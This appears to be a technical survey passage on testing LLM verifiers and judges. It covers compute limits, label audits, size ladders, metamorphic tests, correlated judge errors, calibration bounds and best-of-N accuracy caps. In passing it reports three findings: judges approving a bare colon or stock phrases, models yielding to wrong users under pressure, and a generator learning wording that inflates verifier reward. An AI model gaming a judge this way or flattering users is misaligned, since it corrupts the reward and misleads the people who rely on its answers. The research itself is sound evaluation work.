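If a verifier fails because it lacks compute, a certificate should correct the failure by reducing the work the verifier has to do. For the 300-rule schedule, a generator could list the entries that bear on each rule, so the verifier doesn't have to search for them. But the list might also supply a missing fact or make the answer look more trustworthy.

A control with faulty certificates can separate these effects. If the verifier accepts sound certificates and rejects ones that contain a false entry, it is probably using their content. If it accepts both equally often, the certificate has only made it more lenient.

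Pandit and colleagues asked 23 models to find the first error in a solution, either directly or by marking every step. Marking every step improved balanced F1 for 12 models and lowered it for 11. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.5 to 62.8, while ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. If the length of the check had been the main obstacle for all of them, splitting the check into steps should have helped more consistently. However, the models still marked all the steps in a single response, so giving each step its own run and budget would be a better test.

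A test that supplies a missing fact needs a similar control, because any addition to the prompt can change a verdict. If missing knowledge caused the error in the schedule example, telling the verifier that 6 May is a public holiday should correct it, but adding an irrelevant fact of the same length should not. Ospanov and colleagues gave their graders official solutions and marking schemes, which is a less informative test because these supplied facts, intermediate steps and a marking standard together.

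Rewording changes an answer's presentation but keeps its content. The strongest evidence that presentation matters comes from *Checking the Checkers*, in which language-model judges approved a response consisting only of a colon. Single symbols and stock opening phrases raised the average false positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. A compute limit cannot explain these errors, since a colon contains no argument to check.

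### Auditing the label

Wrong labels are common enough to matter. *Checking the Checkers* reports that they affect 11% of solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of marked solution steps. In an audit of 226,000 responses that rule-based checkers had rejected, 38.5% were correct. These were most often rejected because the checker mishandled language, formatting or notation. Zhou and colleagues reduced this risk by using other matching programs and two language models to check answers that their main checker rejected or could not read.

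Label errors matter more as verifiers improve. Suppose 20 of 1,000 labels are wrong. A verifier that is truly wrong 20% of the time will disagree with about 212 labels and be right in only 16 of those cases. A verifier that is wrong 2% of the time will disagree with about 39 and be right in half of them. Auditing only the disagreements will miss cases where the verifier and the label are both wrong, so an audit should also include a random sample of agreements.

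### Size ladders

A size ladder is a series of generated problems that are alike in wording and grow only in size. For the schedule example, a program could write schedules with 50, 100, 200 and 400 rules, using the same sentence patterns. Half the schedules at each size would follow every rule, and half would break exactly one. The program records which schedules break a rule, so nobody has to label them.

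The position of the broken rule also helps distinguish a compute limit from an ordinary mistake. A verifier that runs out of tokens halfway through the list will catch violations in the first half and miss those in the second, whereas random mistakes should occur throughout.

A drop in accuracy on larger problems doesn't by itself show a compute limit, because small mistakes also add up over a long check. Suppose one verifier never runs out of tokens but makes a mistake in 0.1% of steps. Another makes no mistakes but uses five tokens per step and can run out. The table shows the share of checks each completes without error.

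| Steps in the check | Slips in 0.1% of steps | No slips, 5,000-token cap | No slips, 10,000-token cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,500 | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 0% | 100% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The slips cause a gradual decline that raising the cap does not change, while the cap causes a breaking point that moves from 1,000 steps to 2,000 when the budget doubles. This shift is the strongest sign of a compute limit, because there would be no reason to expect errors from missing knowledge, a wrong label or sensitivity to wording to start at a larger size when the verifier has more tokens.

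How far a larger budget moves the breaking point depends on how quickly the work grows with problem size. If a check takes 2ⁿ tokens for size n, a cap of 5,000 tokens is enough up to size 12, 10,000 up to size 13, and 80,000 only up to size 16. A small budget increase may therefore have no visible effect. A breaking point that stays fixed under much larger budgets suggests a different problem, such as a network that never learned to carry out longer checks.

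In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) tested models on 3-SAT formulas of increasing size, from 5 to 140 variables. The models had to decide whether each formula's conditions could all be met, which is as hard as verifying a bare "yes" or "no". A conventional solver supplied the labels. The researchers also made a satisfiable twin of each unsatisfiable formula with a single edit, such as reversing one variable's required value.

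A pair counted as correct only if the model classified both formulas correctly. A model that always answers "satisfiable" is 50% accurate but gets no pairs right, while independent coin flips get 25% of pairs right. From 25 variables upwards, most models were around 50% accurate, and those that did not specialise in reasoning typically got fewer than 20% of pairs right. They did worse than coin flips because they strongly favoured one answer.

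GPT-5 classified both members correctly in 79% of pairs at 25 variables and 35% at 50. But only about 20% of its runs at 50 variables finished within the time limit, so the 35% must leave out most of the unfinished pairs. If every unfinished pair counted as a failure, the figure would be about 7% at most.

The same study used 2-SAT as a control. Each condition in 2-SAT names only two variables, and fast algorithms can solve every formula. GPT-5 did well on 2-SAT up to 50 variables, so the notation and the number of variables probably do not explain its decline on 3-SAT. The control is imperfect because random 2-SAT formulas become unsatisfiable with far fewer conditions, so they may be shorter than the 3-SAT formulas. Claude Opus 4 also failed on larger 2-SAT formulas, so its failures on 3-SAT are poor evidence that the search was too long.

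A ladder can also vary difficulty while keeping size fixed. Random 3-SAT formulas are hardest for a conventional solver at about 4.26 conditions per variable, and easier at lower or higher ratios. If long searches caused the models' errors, accuracy should dip near that ratio and recover above it. Zhang and colleagues tested formulas with 75 variables and found that most models were accurate when nearly all formulas were satisfiable and almost always wrong when nearly none were. This suggests a bias towards answering "satisfiable", which is a problem with the decision threshold.

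Other problems allow longer ladders whose labels are certain. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026) had a model propose an integral and its solution, then used a computer algebra program to differentiate the solution and check that it matched the integrand. One of their problems is the integral of (sin(ln|x|) − cos(ln|x|))/x². Finding the solution, −sin(ln|x|)/x, takes some insight, but confirming it takes one differentiation. They counted a problem as hard only if it passed this check, because training that rewards difficult problems would otherwise also reward impossible ones.

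### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Testing models on progressively larger versions of a problem can mislead, as a dispute in June 2025 showed. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of increasing size, with a cap of 64,000 tokens for most models. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size on each puzzle. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below the cap. The researchers concluded that the models had a fundamental scaling limit.

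These experiments tested generators, but the critics' objections apply equally to tests of verifiers. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the scoring did not distinguish reasoning failures from output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a Towers of Hanoi solution needs 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so no model could list a 13-disk solution within the output cap.

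This objection does not explain most of the collapse. As Lawsen acknowledges, most models failed before nine disks, where the move list takes only about 5,000 tokens. He now argues that models choose to stop early, and cites an output that broke off "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures. Testing it requires counting the responses that stop early and those that contain an illegal move, which are easy to tell apart.

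Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. Most of the programs were correct, but he ran too few trials for a firm result. If the result holds up, it rules out ignorance of the method as the cause of the models' failures. It does not show that they could carry out 32,767 moves without error, because the program is a textbook example that they could have recalled.

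The strongest objection concerns River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left together. Lawsen pointed out that with a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so a model that correctly recognised this would still have scored zero. An audit would have caught this wrong label. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that a boat for k people can get up to 2k − 1 pairs across if k is two or three, and any number of pairs if k is four or more. The paper repeated the experiment with only solvable puzzles.

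The number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this works for any number of pairs. Adding pairs makes the solution longer but requires no further search. According to Lawsen, the prompt for Blocks World, another of the puzzles, asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a valid one, but the scoring accepted any valid solution.

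The critics were right about River Crossing and about the need to separate unfinished outputs from wrong ones, but their objections do not explain the failures on solvable puzzles that fit well within the cap. Those failures are not good evidence of a compute limit either, because the models left much of their budget unused and a higher cap would probably not have changed the point at which they failed.

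Researchers also have to decide how to count a verifier's unfinished checks, and the choice can greatly change its measured accuracy. Suppose a verifier is given 100 hard cases, runs out of tokens on 60 and gives the right verdict on 30 of the other 40. Its accuracy is 30% if unfinished checks count as errors, 60% if each counts as half right, and 75% if they are left out. Zhou and colleagues counted them as half right, while Lu and colleagues left them out.

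Reporting unfinished checks separately from wrong verdicts avoids confusing a compute limit with an ordinary mistake. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "fail" for a complete but invalid answer and "collapse" for an answer that is incomplete or unreadable when the budget ends. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests judges that can see a reference answer, allows an "undefined" verdict. With a budget of ten tokens, models that always reason first used all ten before reaching a verdict.

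### The closest study to a full set of tests

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these tests in a study of whether models give in to users. A model first answered a question. A scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer three times, and the researchers recorded whether the model had adopted that answer by the end. The model had to check the user's claim to have a good reason for resisting it.

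The logic puzzles came in 12 matched pairs. Both questions in a pair used the same list of clues, but one question's wrong answer contradicted a single clue, while refuting the other's required combining at least 4, 8, 12 or 16 clues. A solver certified these minimums. This increased the work of checking without making the puzzle longer, which a series of increasingly large puzzles cannot do.

With reasoning switched off, eight models adopted the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough to refute it, and in 48.0% when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues. The number of clues at which the error rate rose sharply varied by model. GLM-5.2 went from 13.2% at four clues to 66.7% at eight, while Claude Sonnet 5 stayed near zero up to eight clues and reached 29.7% at twelve.

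Yang and colleagues then reran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna with maximum reasoning. On the puzzles that needed several clues, the share of wrong answers adopted fell from 19.2% to zero for Claude and from 12.5% to zero for GPT. The breaking point moved beyond the largest puzzles the researchers could score, as expected from a compute limit.

Missing data weaken the result for Claude. At maximum reasoning, its replies on 14 items, mostly the largest puzzles and systems of equations, exceeded the 64,000-token budget, and the researchers treated them as unobserved. Those items are the most likely to show the new point at which Claude starts to fail. Among conversations observed at both settings, the drop was 7.8 percentage points, compared with 19.2 overall.

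Several rival explanations fit these data badly. Models adopted wrong answers to simple factual questions only 1.3% of the time, so they did not simply give in to every confident user. The user's wording also made little difference. Across all tasks, plain repetition succeeded in 15.0% of conversations, logical fallacies in 12.9% and emotional appeals in 13.2%. On the harder puzzles, models gave in 35.5% of the time when they could not reliably solve the puzzle and 3.5% when they could.

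The experiment used only three puzzle pairs at each of the larger sizes and two reasoning settings, so it shows that the breaking point moved but not how it depends on the budget. It also did not supply certificates or missing facts. A model that yields to a user may behave differently from a verifier that judges a generator's answer. No published study appears to have run all seven tests on the same verifier.

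## How can verifier errors be found without an answer key?

Researchers usually find a verifier's errors by comparing its verdicts with known answers, but the hardest problems may have no known answers. Researchers can still prove some verdicts wrong by checking whether verdicts on related questions contradict each other, or by building cases whose answers they know in advance. These methods tend to miss errors that a verifier makes consistently, and they do not measure how often it errs on real hard cases.

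### Program checking

Computer scientists faced this problem in ordinary software long before language models. In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1989) proposed testing a program's answer to one question by asking it others. Computational Complexity's *Is Satisfiability Checkable?* (2004) defines a checker as a fast randomised program that can run the program P on any inputs, and then either confirms P's answer to a question x or reports that P is faulty. With high probability, the checker must report a fault if P's answer to x is wrong, and confirm the answer if P is right on every input. If P is right on x but wrong on some other input, either output is allowed.

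Take a program that decides whether any assignment of true or false to A, B and C meets these conditions:

- A is true or B is true.
- A is false or C is true.
- A is false or C is false.
- B is false or C is true.

The program answers "yes". To check this, the checker fixes the variables one at a time.

| Can all four conditions be met | Program's answer |
|---|---|
| with nothing fixed? | Yes |
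| with A true? | No |
| with A false? | Yes |
| with A false and B true? | Yes |
| with A false, B true and C true? | Yes |

This produces a full assignment, which the checker can itself test against the four conditions. The assignment meets them all, so the original "yes" is right even if the program is unreliable on other formulas. If the program had answered "no" both with A true and with A false, those answers would have contradicted its original "yes". With n variables, the checker needs at most 2n further questions.

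Adding a fifth condition, that B is false or C is false, leaves no assignment that meets all five. The right answer is then "no", and a correct program will also answer "no" however the checker fixes the variables. But a faulty program that always answers "no" gives the same answers, so they don't show that the program is correct. The checker could try all eight assignments itself, but with 40 variables there are about a trillion. A cleverer set of questions might work, and in 2004 the blog listed whether satisfiability has a checker as an open question. Written proofs of a "no" can also be very long. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest ones at recent solver competitions were starting to reach a terabyte.

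### Self-testing and consistent mistakes

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed a related method, self-testing, which estimates whether a program is right on most inputs. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, illustrates it with a program that finds remainders. If the program divides by 7, the sum of its remainders for two random numbers, minus 7 if that sum is 7 or more, should equal its remainder for the two numbers added together. For example, 37 leaves 2, 63 leaves 0, and their sum, 100, leaves 2.

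A program that returns 0 for every number passes this test, because 0 + 0 = 0. So does a program that always returns twice the correct remainder, again subtracting 7 where necessary. The method therefore adds a second test, which checks that adding 1 to the input raises the remainder by 1 or changes it from 6 to 0. Both faulty programs fail this second test. A program that passes both tests nearly every time is correct on most inputs.

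Such a program can then correct its own rare mistakes. To find the remainder of a number, the user splits it at random into two parts, adds the program's answers for the parts, repeats this with other splits, and takes the most common total. If the program is right on 80% of random inputs, each split gives a wrong total at most 40% of the time, so with enough splits the most common total is almost certainly right.

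This correction works because random splitting turns every number into two random ones, so no number stays difficult. Learned verifiers lack this property. A hard proof is still hard when reworded, and a verifier that cannot follow one version may make the same mistake on all of them. The relations between verdicts are also looser than those between remainders. A verifier that accepts everything will pass a test of whether it treats rewordings of an answer alike, just as the program that always returns 0 passes the addition test.

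Contradictions still reveal errors. If two verdicts cannot both be true, at least one is wrong, however the verifier reached them.

### Rewriting answers without changing their meaning

Metamorphic testing changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output. If 1/2 is a correct answer, so is 0.5, and a verifier that rejects 0.5 has made an error. A change can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, such as replacing 120 with 121, and a verifier that accepts the new answer has made an error.

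Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, applied this method to four programs that compare an answer with a reference. None is a learned verifier, but the design would suit one. Xin took 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and applied 43 kinds of change, such as rewriting a fraction as a decimal or adding a full stop. This produced 307,420 verdicts without anyone labelling a case. Xin also recorded crashes separately from rejections, because a program that crashes on a wrong answer has not correctly rejected it.

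| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Cases with a verdict | Accepted when it gave a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math's text normaliser | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Three-stage cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

The inputs were not quite identical, although Xin describes them that way. Each checker's score covers only the formats it is meant to handle, which left between 22,953 and 31,266 rewrites per checker. Some of the spread may come from this difference. Still, the two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of equivalent pairs, so the choice of setting matters.

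Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's default setting. More dangerously, the cascade treats numbers within 0.01% of each other as equal, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. Its overall acceptance rate of 16.0% on these wrong answers hides this pattern.

Xin points out that these figures are not error rates in normal use, because real generators do not produce the 43 kinds of change equally often.

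A tester can detect errors in a reference-free verifier without knowing which answers are correct. If the verifier accepts 1/2 and rejects 0.5 as the answer to the same problem, one of those verdicts must be wrong, though the contradiction does not show which.

Rewording whole solutions is a less certain test than rewriting numbers, because a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, but it can still show how much a verifier's scores depend on wording. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study that used a step verifier as the reward for training a generator. When the researchers rephrased the generator's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. If the paraphrases kept the reasoning intact, much of what the generator had learned was to use wording that the verifier scored highly.

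Metamorphic tests miss any error that the verifier repeats on the rewritten version, and most rewrites don't change the work of checking. Some rewrites, however, can expose a compute limit. In the earlier example of a staff schedule that breaks rule 212 of 300, the verifier had enough tokens to check only 150 rules. Listing the rules in reverse order moves the broken rule to 89th place, among those the verifier can check. Because the two versions mean the same thing, a change from acceptance to rejection reveals the error without a label.

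### Planting known mistakes

A tester can also put a mistake into a solution and see whether the verifier finds it. A single false step makes a proof invalid, so the tester doesn't need to know whether the original proof was valid. Measuring false rejections still requires solutions known to be correct, because a verifier that rejects everything would get a perfect score on the faulty ones.

Mistakes planted to test a verifier are often too easy to spot. Suppose a solution multiplies 12 by 15 to get 180, then adds 40 to get 220. If the tester changes only the 180 to 170, the next line reads 170 + 40 = 220, which is plainly wrong. If the tester also changes the total to 210, everything after the mistake is consistent, and a verifier has to redo the multiplication to find it. In case studies, Zhou and colleagues found that strong generators make errors like this, so a test for hard cases should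 carry each planted mistake through the rest of the solution.

Testers can use planted mistakes to estimate how many real ones a verifier has missed, but the estimate depends on whether real mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones. Suppose the verifier finds 80 of 100 planted mistakes and 40 real ones that experts confirm. If it also finds 80% of real mistakes, there are about 50 in total and it missed about 10. If it finds only 40% of them, there are about 100 and it missed about 60. Testers cannot tell from the planted mistakes alone which estimate is right.

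Size ladders give the tester full control over difficulty as well, but they cover only the kinds of problem that a program can generate.

### Verdicts that cannot all be true

Many problems have exactly one correct answer. If a verifier accepts both 12 and 15 as the value of x in such a problem, at least one acceptance is wrong. Applying this rule to many problems can put a firm upper limit on the verifier's accuracy.

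Suppose a tester collects ten different answers to each of 100 problems, and the verifier accepts 250 of the 1,000. If each problem has only one correct answer, at most 100 of the answers can be correct, so at least 150 acceptances are wrong and precision is at most 40%. The false positive rate must be at least 150/900, or about 17%, and this minimum is higher if some problems have no correct answer among the ten. The tester can calculate these limits without knowing any of the correct answers, but must count equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5 as one answer.

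A statement and its negation make another useful pair. Testing such pairs would probably have shown, without labels, that Gemma 4 31B answered "true" to everything at its smaller token cap.

Sometimes a contradiction also shows which verdict is wrong. If a verifier accepts a route as the shortest through a list of cities, any valid shorter route proves that verdict wrong, but failing to find one doesn't prove it right.

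A generative verifier can also contradict itself within one response. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, use this to estimate how far to trust each verdict of a model that checks claims against a source document. Their method looks mainly at three things in the written reasoning:

- the share of steps that agree with the final verdict
- how one-sided the findings on individual claims are
- whether the passages that the model quotes appear in the source

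It combines these with simpler features, such as the length of the reasoning, into one confidence score.

Qi and colleagues work at the job site Indeed, which uses a set of tests to check AI-written text. On three of these tests, the method flagged 17–23% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts, and these included 71–88% of the model's errors. The reported accuracies imply that roughly 40–70% of the flagged verdicts were wrong, compared with 12–17% of all verdicts. These figures probably overstate the method's performance somewhat, because Qi and colleagues chose the best threshold for each test. On public benchmarks, the token probabilities of an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, were of little use because they were above 0.999 for more than 99% of its verdicts, right or wrong.

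The method needs labelled verdicts to set the weights of its features, so it still depends partly on an answer key. But weights from a public fact-checking benchmark carried over to Indeed's data, with an AUC of 0.76. How well the method works also depends on the type of error. On a test for overpromising, where the reasoning has less structure, its AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. It also won't flag a gap in a proof that the verifier overlooks.

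### Nine judges, about two votes

Disagreement between verifiers can reveal errors, but not the errors they share. Warmbrand gives an old version of this objection from software testing, that a second program may well contain the same mistake as the first. The objection applies more strongly to language models because they share much of their training data and many of their training methods.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the errors of nine models from seven companies overlap. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The correlation between two models' errors, which is 1 if they err on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors are unrelated, averaged 0.391 across all pairs of models.

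A formula from survey sampling turns this into an effective number of votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation r,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With k = 9 and r = 0.391, the formula gives 9/4.13, or about 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The formula describes how much the average of the votes fluctuates, so the panel need not be exactly as accurate as two independent judges. Voting also barely improved accuracy, with the majority right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%.

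Kohli's figures also show how well disagreement works as an alarm:

| Votes | Items | Panel's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All nine agree | 319 | 29 (9%) |
| At least one disagrees | 681 | 251 (37%) |

A person who reviewed every item with any disagreement among the models would catch 251 of the 280 errors, or 90%. But this means reviewing 68% of all items, and a random 68% would contain about 191 of the errors. Unanimity is also much weaker evidence than it looks, because the models were wrong on 9% of the items on which they all agreed, compared with about 0.02% if they had erred independently.

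Doubtful labels could explain some of the overlap, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, but they do not explain most of it. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the effective number of votes rose only to 2.67. The effective number was 1.99 on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. Asking the models to reason before judging sentence pairs lowered the number to 1.94.

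Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. The average correlation between models' errors was about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies, and the two models whose errors overlapped most were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lu and colleagues found a clearer benefit from mixing families, but they measured how well a verifier catches a generator's mistakes rather than how correlated the models' errors are. Neither result shows how correlated verifiers are on hard proofs, and Kohli's tasks included no proofs.

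Agreement between verifiers is also weaker evidence when they share a compute limit. Two verifiers with the same token cap may run out of tokens on the same long checks and fall back on the same verdict, so they would agree because of the limit. Comparing verdicts reached under a small budget with those reached under a much larger one is more likely to reveal such cases.

When verifiers disagree about an answer, rejecting it is a sensible default. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which most of the answers the verifiers disagreed on were incorrect.

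### Why scores alone cannot prove calibration

These tests can reveal particular errors, but *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves that without labels, no method is guaranteed to determine whether a verifier's scores are calibrated.

The proof compares two possible worlds. In both, a verifier receives the same answers, writes the same reasoning and scores every answer 0.80. In one world 80% of the answers are correct, and in the other 30% are. A method that uses no labels gets the same data in both, so it must give the same estimate of the calibration error, but the true errors are 0 and 0.50. An estimate of 0.25 is wrong by 0.25 in both worlds, and any other estimate is further off in one of them. More samples, a better judge or access to the network's parameters would not help as long as both worlds remain possible.

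Wang states the bound as an unavoidable error of up to 0.50. Reaching 0.50 requires two worlds whose calibration errors differ by 1, which is possible only if all the scores are close to 0 or 1. An answer scored 0.80 can be off by at most 0.80, so the bound for scores like these is at most 0.40.

The theorem is about the worst case, so there are two ways around it. One is to construct test cases with known answers, such as planted mistakes, off-by-one answers and size ladders. A tester can measure the verifier's calibration on these directly, but its scores may behave differently on real problems.

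The other way is to know a fact that rules out one of the two worlds. Suppose each problem has only one correct answer, and a verifier gives ten different answers to each problem an average score of 0.60. At most 10% of the answers can be correct, so even without labels we know that the verifier is severely miscalibrated, with scores at least 0.50 too high on average.

Wang also writes that self-evaluation provides "zero information" about calibration, but the theorem shows only that it gives no guarantee in the worst case. Self-evaluation could still provide useful evidence in ordinary cases. Wang's own measurements do little to support the stronger claim. For three models on MMLU, the correlation between a model's confidence and the size of its calibration error was between 0.39 and 0.53, which is moderate, although a figure caption calls it "near-zero".

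Wang relies on most of these correlations not being statistically significant, but that leaves the question open. Each correlation compares groups of answers, and judging by the published p-values, there were often only three to nine groups. With three groups, a rank correlation of 0.5 has a p-value of 0.67, so the test could easily miss a real relationship. The paper also gives the share of non-significant results as 80% in one place and 89% in another.

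### How many labels are enough

Even with labels, measuring the calibration error of a verifier on hard cases takes more of them than many benchmarks contain. Wang gives the typical error of the estimate as about

(L·ε / m)^(1/3)

Here m is the number of labelled answers and ε is the error rate. L limits how fast the gap between score and accuracy can change. If L = 1, two answers whose scores differ by 0.10 can have gaps that differ by at most 0.10.

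The cube root comes from balancing two errors when choosing the number of bins. With B bins, the gap can vary by up to L/B within a bin, so the bin's average can differ from the gap at a given point by that much. Each bin contains about m/B labels, so the random error in its average is about √(ε·B/m). Adding bins reduces the first error and increases the second. The two are equal when B is (L²·m/ε)^(1/3), and each then equals Wang's formula.

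If L = 1 and ε = 0.5 for hard cases, 200 labels are best split into about seven bins of 27 answers each. The calibration error is then known only to within about 0.14, so a verifier with a measured error of 0.10 might be perfectly calibrated. Halving the uncertainty takes eight times as many labels, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 0.5/0.05³, or 4,000 labels.

These figures are somewhat too pessimistic for hard cases. The formula uses ε for the variance of a single label, which is accurate only when errors are rare. When half the answers are correct, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

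| Labelled answers | Uncertainty by Wang's formula | With a variance of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The formula also omits a constant factor, so the numbers are rough estimates of scale, not exact thresholds. Even so, a benchmark with 200 hard problems is too small to rank two fairly well-calibrated verifiers by their expected calibration error.

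Wang claims that choosing which answers to label, based on their scores and the labels so far, lowers the uncertainty to about √(ε/m). For 200 labels this would be 0.05 instead of 0.14. However, the proof relies on the false assumption that if the gap between score and accuracy can change only slowly, it cannot stay near zero for long. Such a gap can stay near zero everywhere, as it does for any well-calibrated verifier. Choosing answers this way may still help, but the claimed reduction is unproved.

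Simpler questions can be answered with far fewer labels. With 200 random hard cases, average overconfidence has a standard error of about 0.035, so overconfidence of 0.10 would usually be detectable. Platt scaling is also much easier to fit than a separate correction for every bin. When experts must label the problems by hand, average overconfidence is therefore worth measuring first.

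## What can be done with cases a fixed verifier cannot decide?

When a verifier cannot decide a case, the response that takes the least compute is to draw more answers and keep the one that scores best. A developer can also use the verifier's outputs to train a better generator. Both methods rely on the verifier as it is, so they help little where its scores carry no information. A developer can instead bring in computation from outside the verifier by deferring to a stronger check, asking for a proof, or having stronger models argue.

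### Drawing more answers

Suppose a user keeps drawing answers to a problem until one scores above a threshold. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROC-N-Reroll*, prove that the accuracy of this method depends only on the base rate for that problem and on the verifier's ROC curve. This curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. If the base rate is π, the true positive rate T and the false positive rate F, then

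accuracy = T·π / (T·π + F·(1 − π))

This is the verifier's precision, and the user needs 1/(T·π + F·(1 − π)) draws on average. A stricter threshold lowers F towards zero, but T usually falls towards zero too. The accuracy then depends on the ratio of T to F near zero, which is the slope m of the ROC curve at its starting point:

cap = m·π / (m·π + 1 − π)

When choosing the highest-scoring of N answers, accuracy approaches the same cap as N grows. The cap disappears only if some correct answers score higher than every wrong answer. If a check needs so much more compute than the verifier has that correct and wrong answers get the same scores, m is 1 and the cap is π, the accuracy of a single draw.

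The table compares two invented verifiers on a problem with a base rate of 10%.

| Threshold | Verifier | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average draws | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A and B | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |
| Loose | A and B | 90% | 30% | 2.8 | 25% |
| Strict | A | 30% | 1% | 26 | 77% |
| Strict | B | 5% | 1% | 71 | 36% |
| Very strict | A | 3% | 0.1% | 256 | 77% |
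| Very strict | B | 0.5% | 0.1% | 714 | 36% |

With up to about three draws, the two verifiers are indistinguishable. With more draws, A reaches 77% and B never exceeds 36%. Results from small budgets only reflect how well a verifier filters out the worst answers, whereas the cap depends on how reliable its highest scores are. Dorner and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the shape of the curve, results from a small budget are consistent with an eventual accuracy of either 0% or 100%. They observed a milder version of this on grade-school mathematics problems, where verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy with few draws but different accuracies with many.

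The cap can be far below the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that with thousands of attempts per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 98% of a set of MATH problems, but the accuracy of a majority vote over its answers stayed near 43%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found a similar gap when a reward model chose the answer.

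Asking for more verdicts on each answer doesn't reliably raise the cap. It lowers the cap exactly when it multiplies the false positive rate by a larger factor than the true positive rate. Iyengar compared a single verdict with a majority of nine, each from a judge chosen at random out of eight. On MATH-500, the extra votes raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the cap fell slightly. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points when there were 64 answers to choose from.

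Filtering can also lower the success rate when no other answer is available to replace a rejected one. On a set of software tasks with one attempt each, a verifier with a threshold of 0.5 reduced the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. Iyengar proposes measuring the error rates on a small labelled pilot and using them to calculate the best split between answers and verdicts. On new problems, this method came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. But it requires labels from similar problems, and such labels may not exist for the hardest ones.

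Drawing more candidates can make the chosen answer worse. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026), a simple learned verifier scored short programs by their surface features. The quality of its top choice peaked at about 512 candidates. At 2,048 candidates, its choice gave the right output on only 10% of test inputs, compared with 83% when the researchers chose by running the programs. This was a toy task, and in a larger version quality levelled off instead of falling. For answers that are simply right or wrong, Dorner and colleagues prove that drawing more candidates cannot lower accuracy if the ROC curve never gets steeper as the false positive rate rises. Accuracy can therefore fall only if the verifier's highest scores are less reliable than some lower ones.

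Checking partial answers can save much more work than checking finished ones. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) prove that some intractable generation problems become tractable with a verifier that can tell whether a partial answer still has a valid completion. This check can be hard for a verifier with fixed compute. For 3-SAT, deciding whether a partial assignment has a valid completion is as hard as the original problem. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* also shows that seemingly harmless errors in a learned step verifier can build up into severe failures. For example, if a verifier has a 1% chance of approving a fatal mistake at each of 200 steps, only 13% of answers will contain no such mistake.

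### Training the generator on the verdicts

Many training methods compare each answer's reward with the average for its group, as Agnihotri and Kapoor's did. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, a correct answer earns the true positive rate on average and a wrong answer earns the false positive rate, so the learning signal depends on the difference:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

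Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this implies when errors are random. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, then

rate of change of p = −η · J · p² · (1 − p)² / σ

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The generator improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. If p is exactly 1, nothing changes, because there is no correct answer to reward. Even a perfect verifier therefore cannot start the learning on a problem that the generator never solves.

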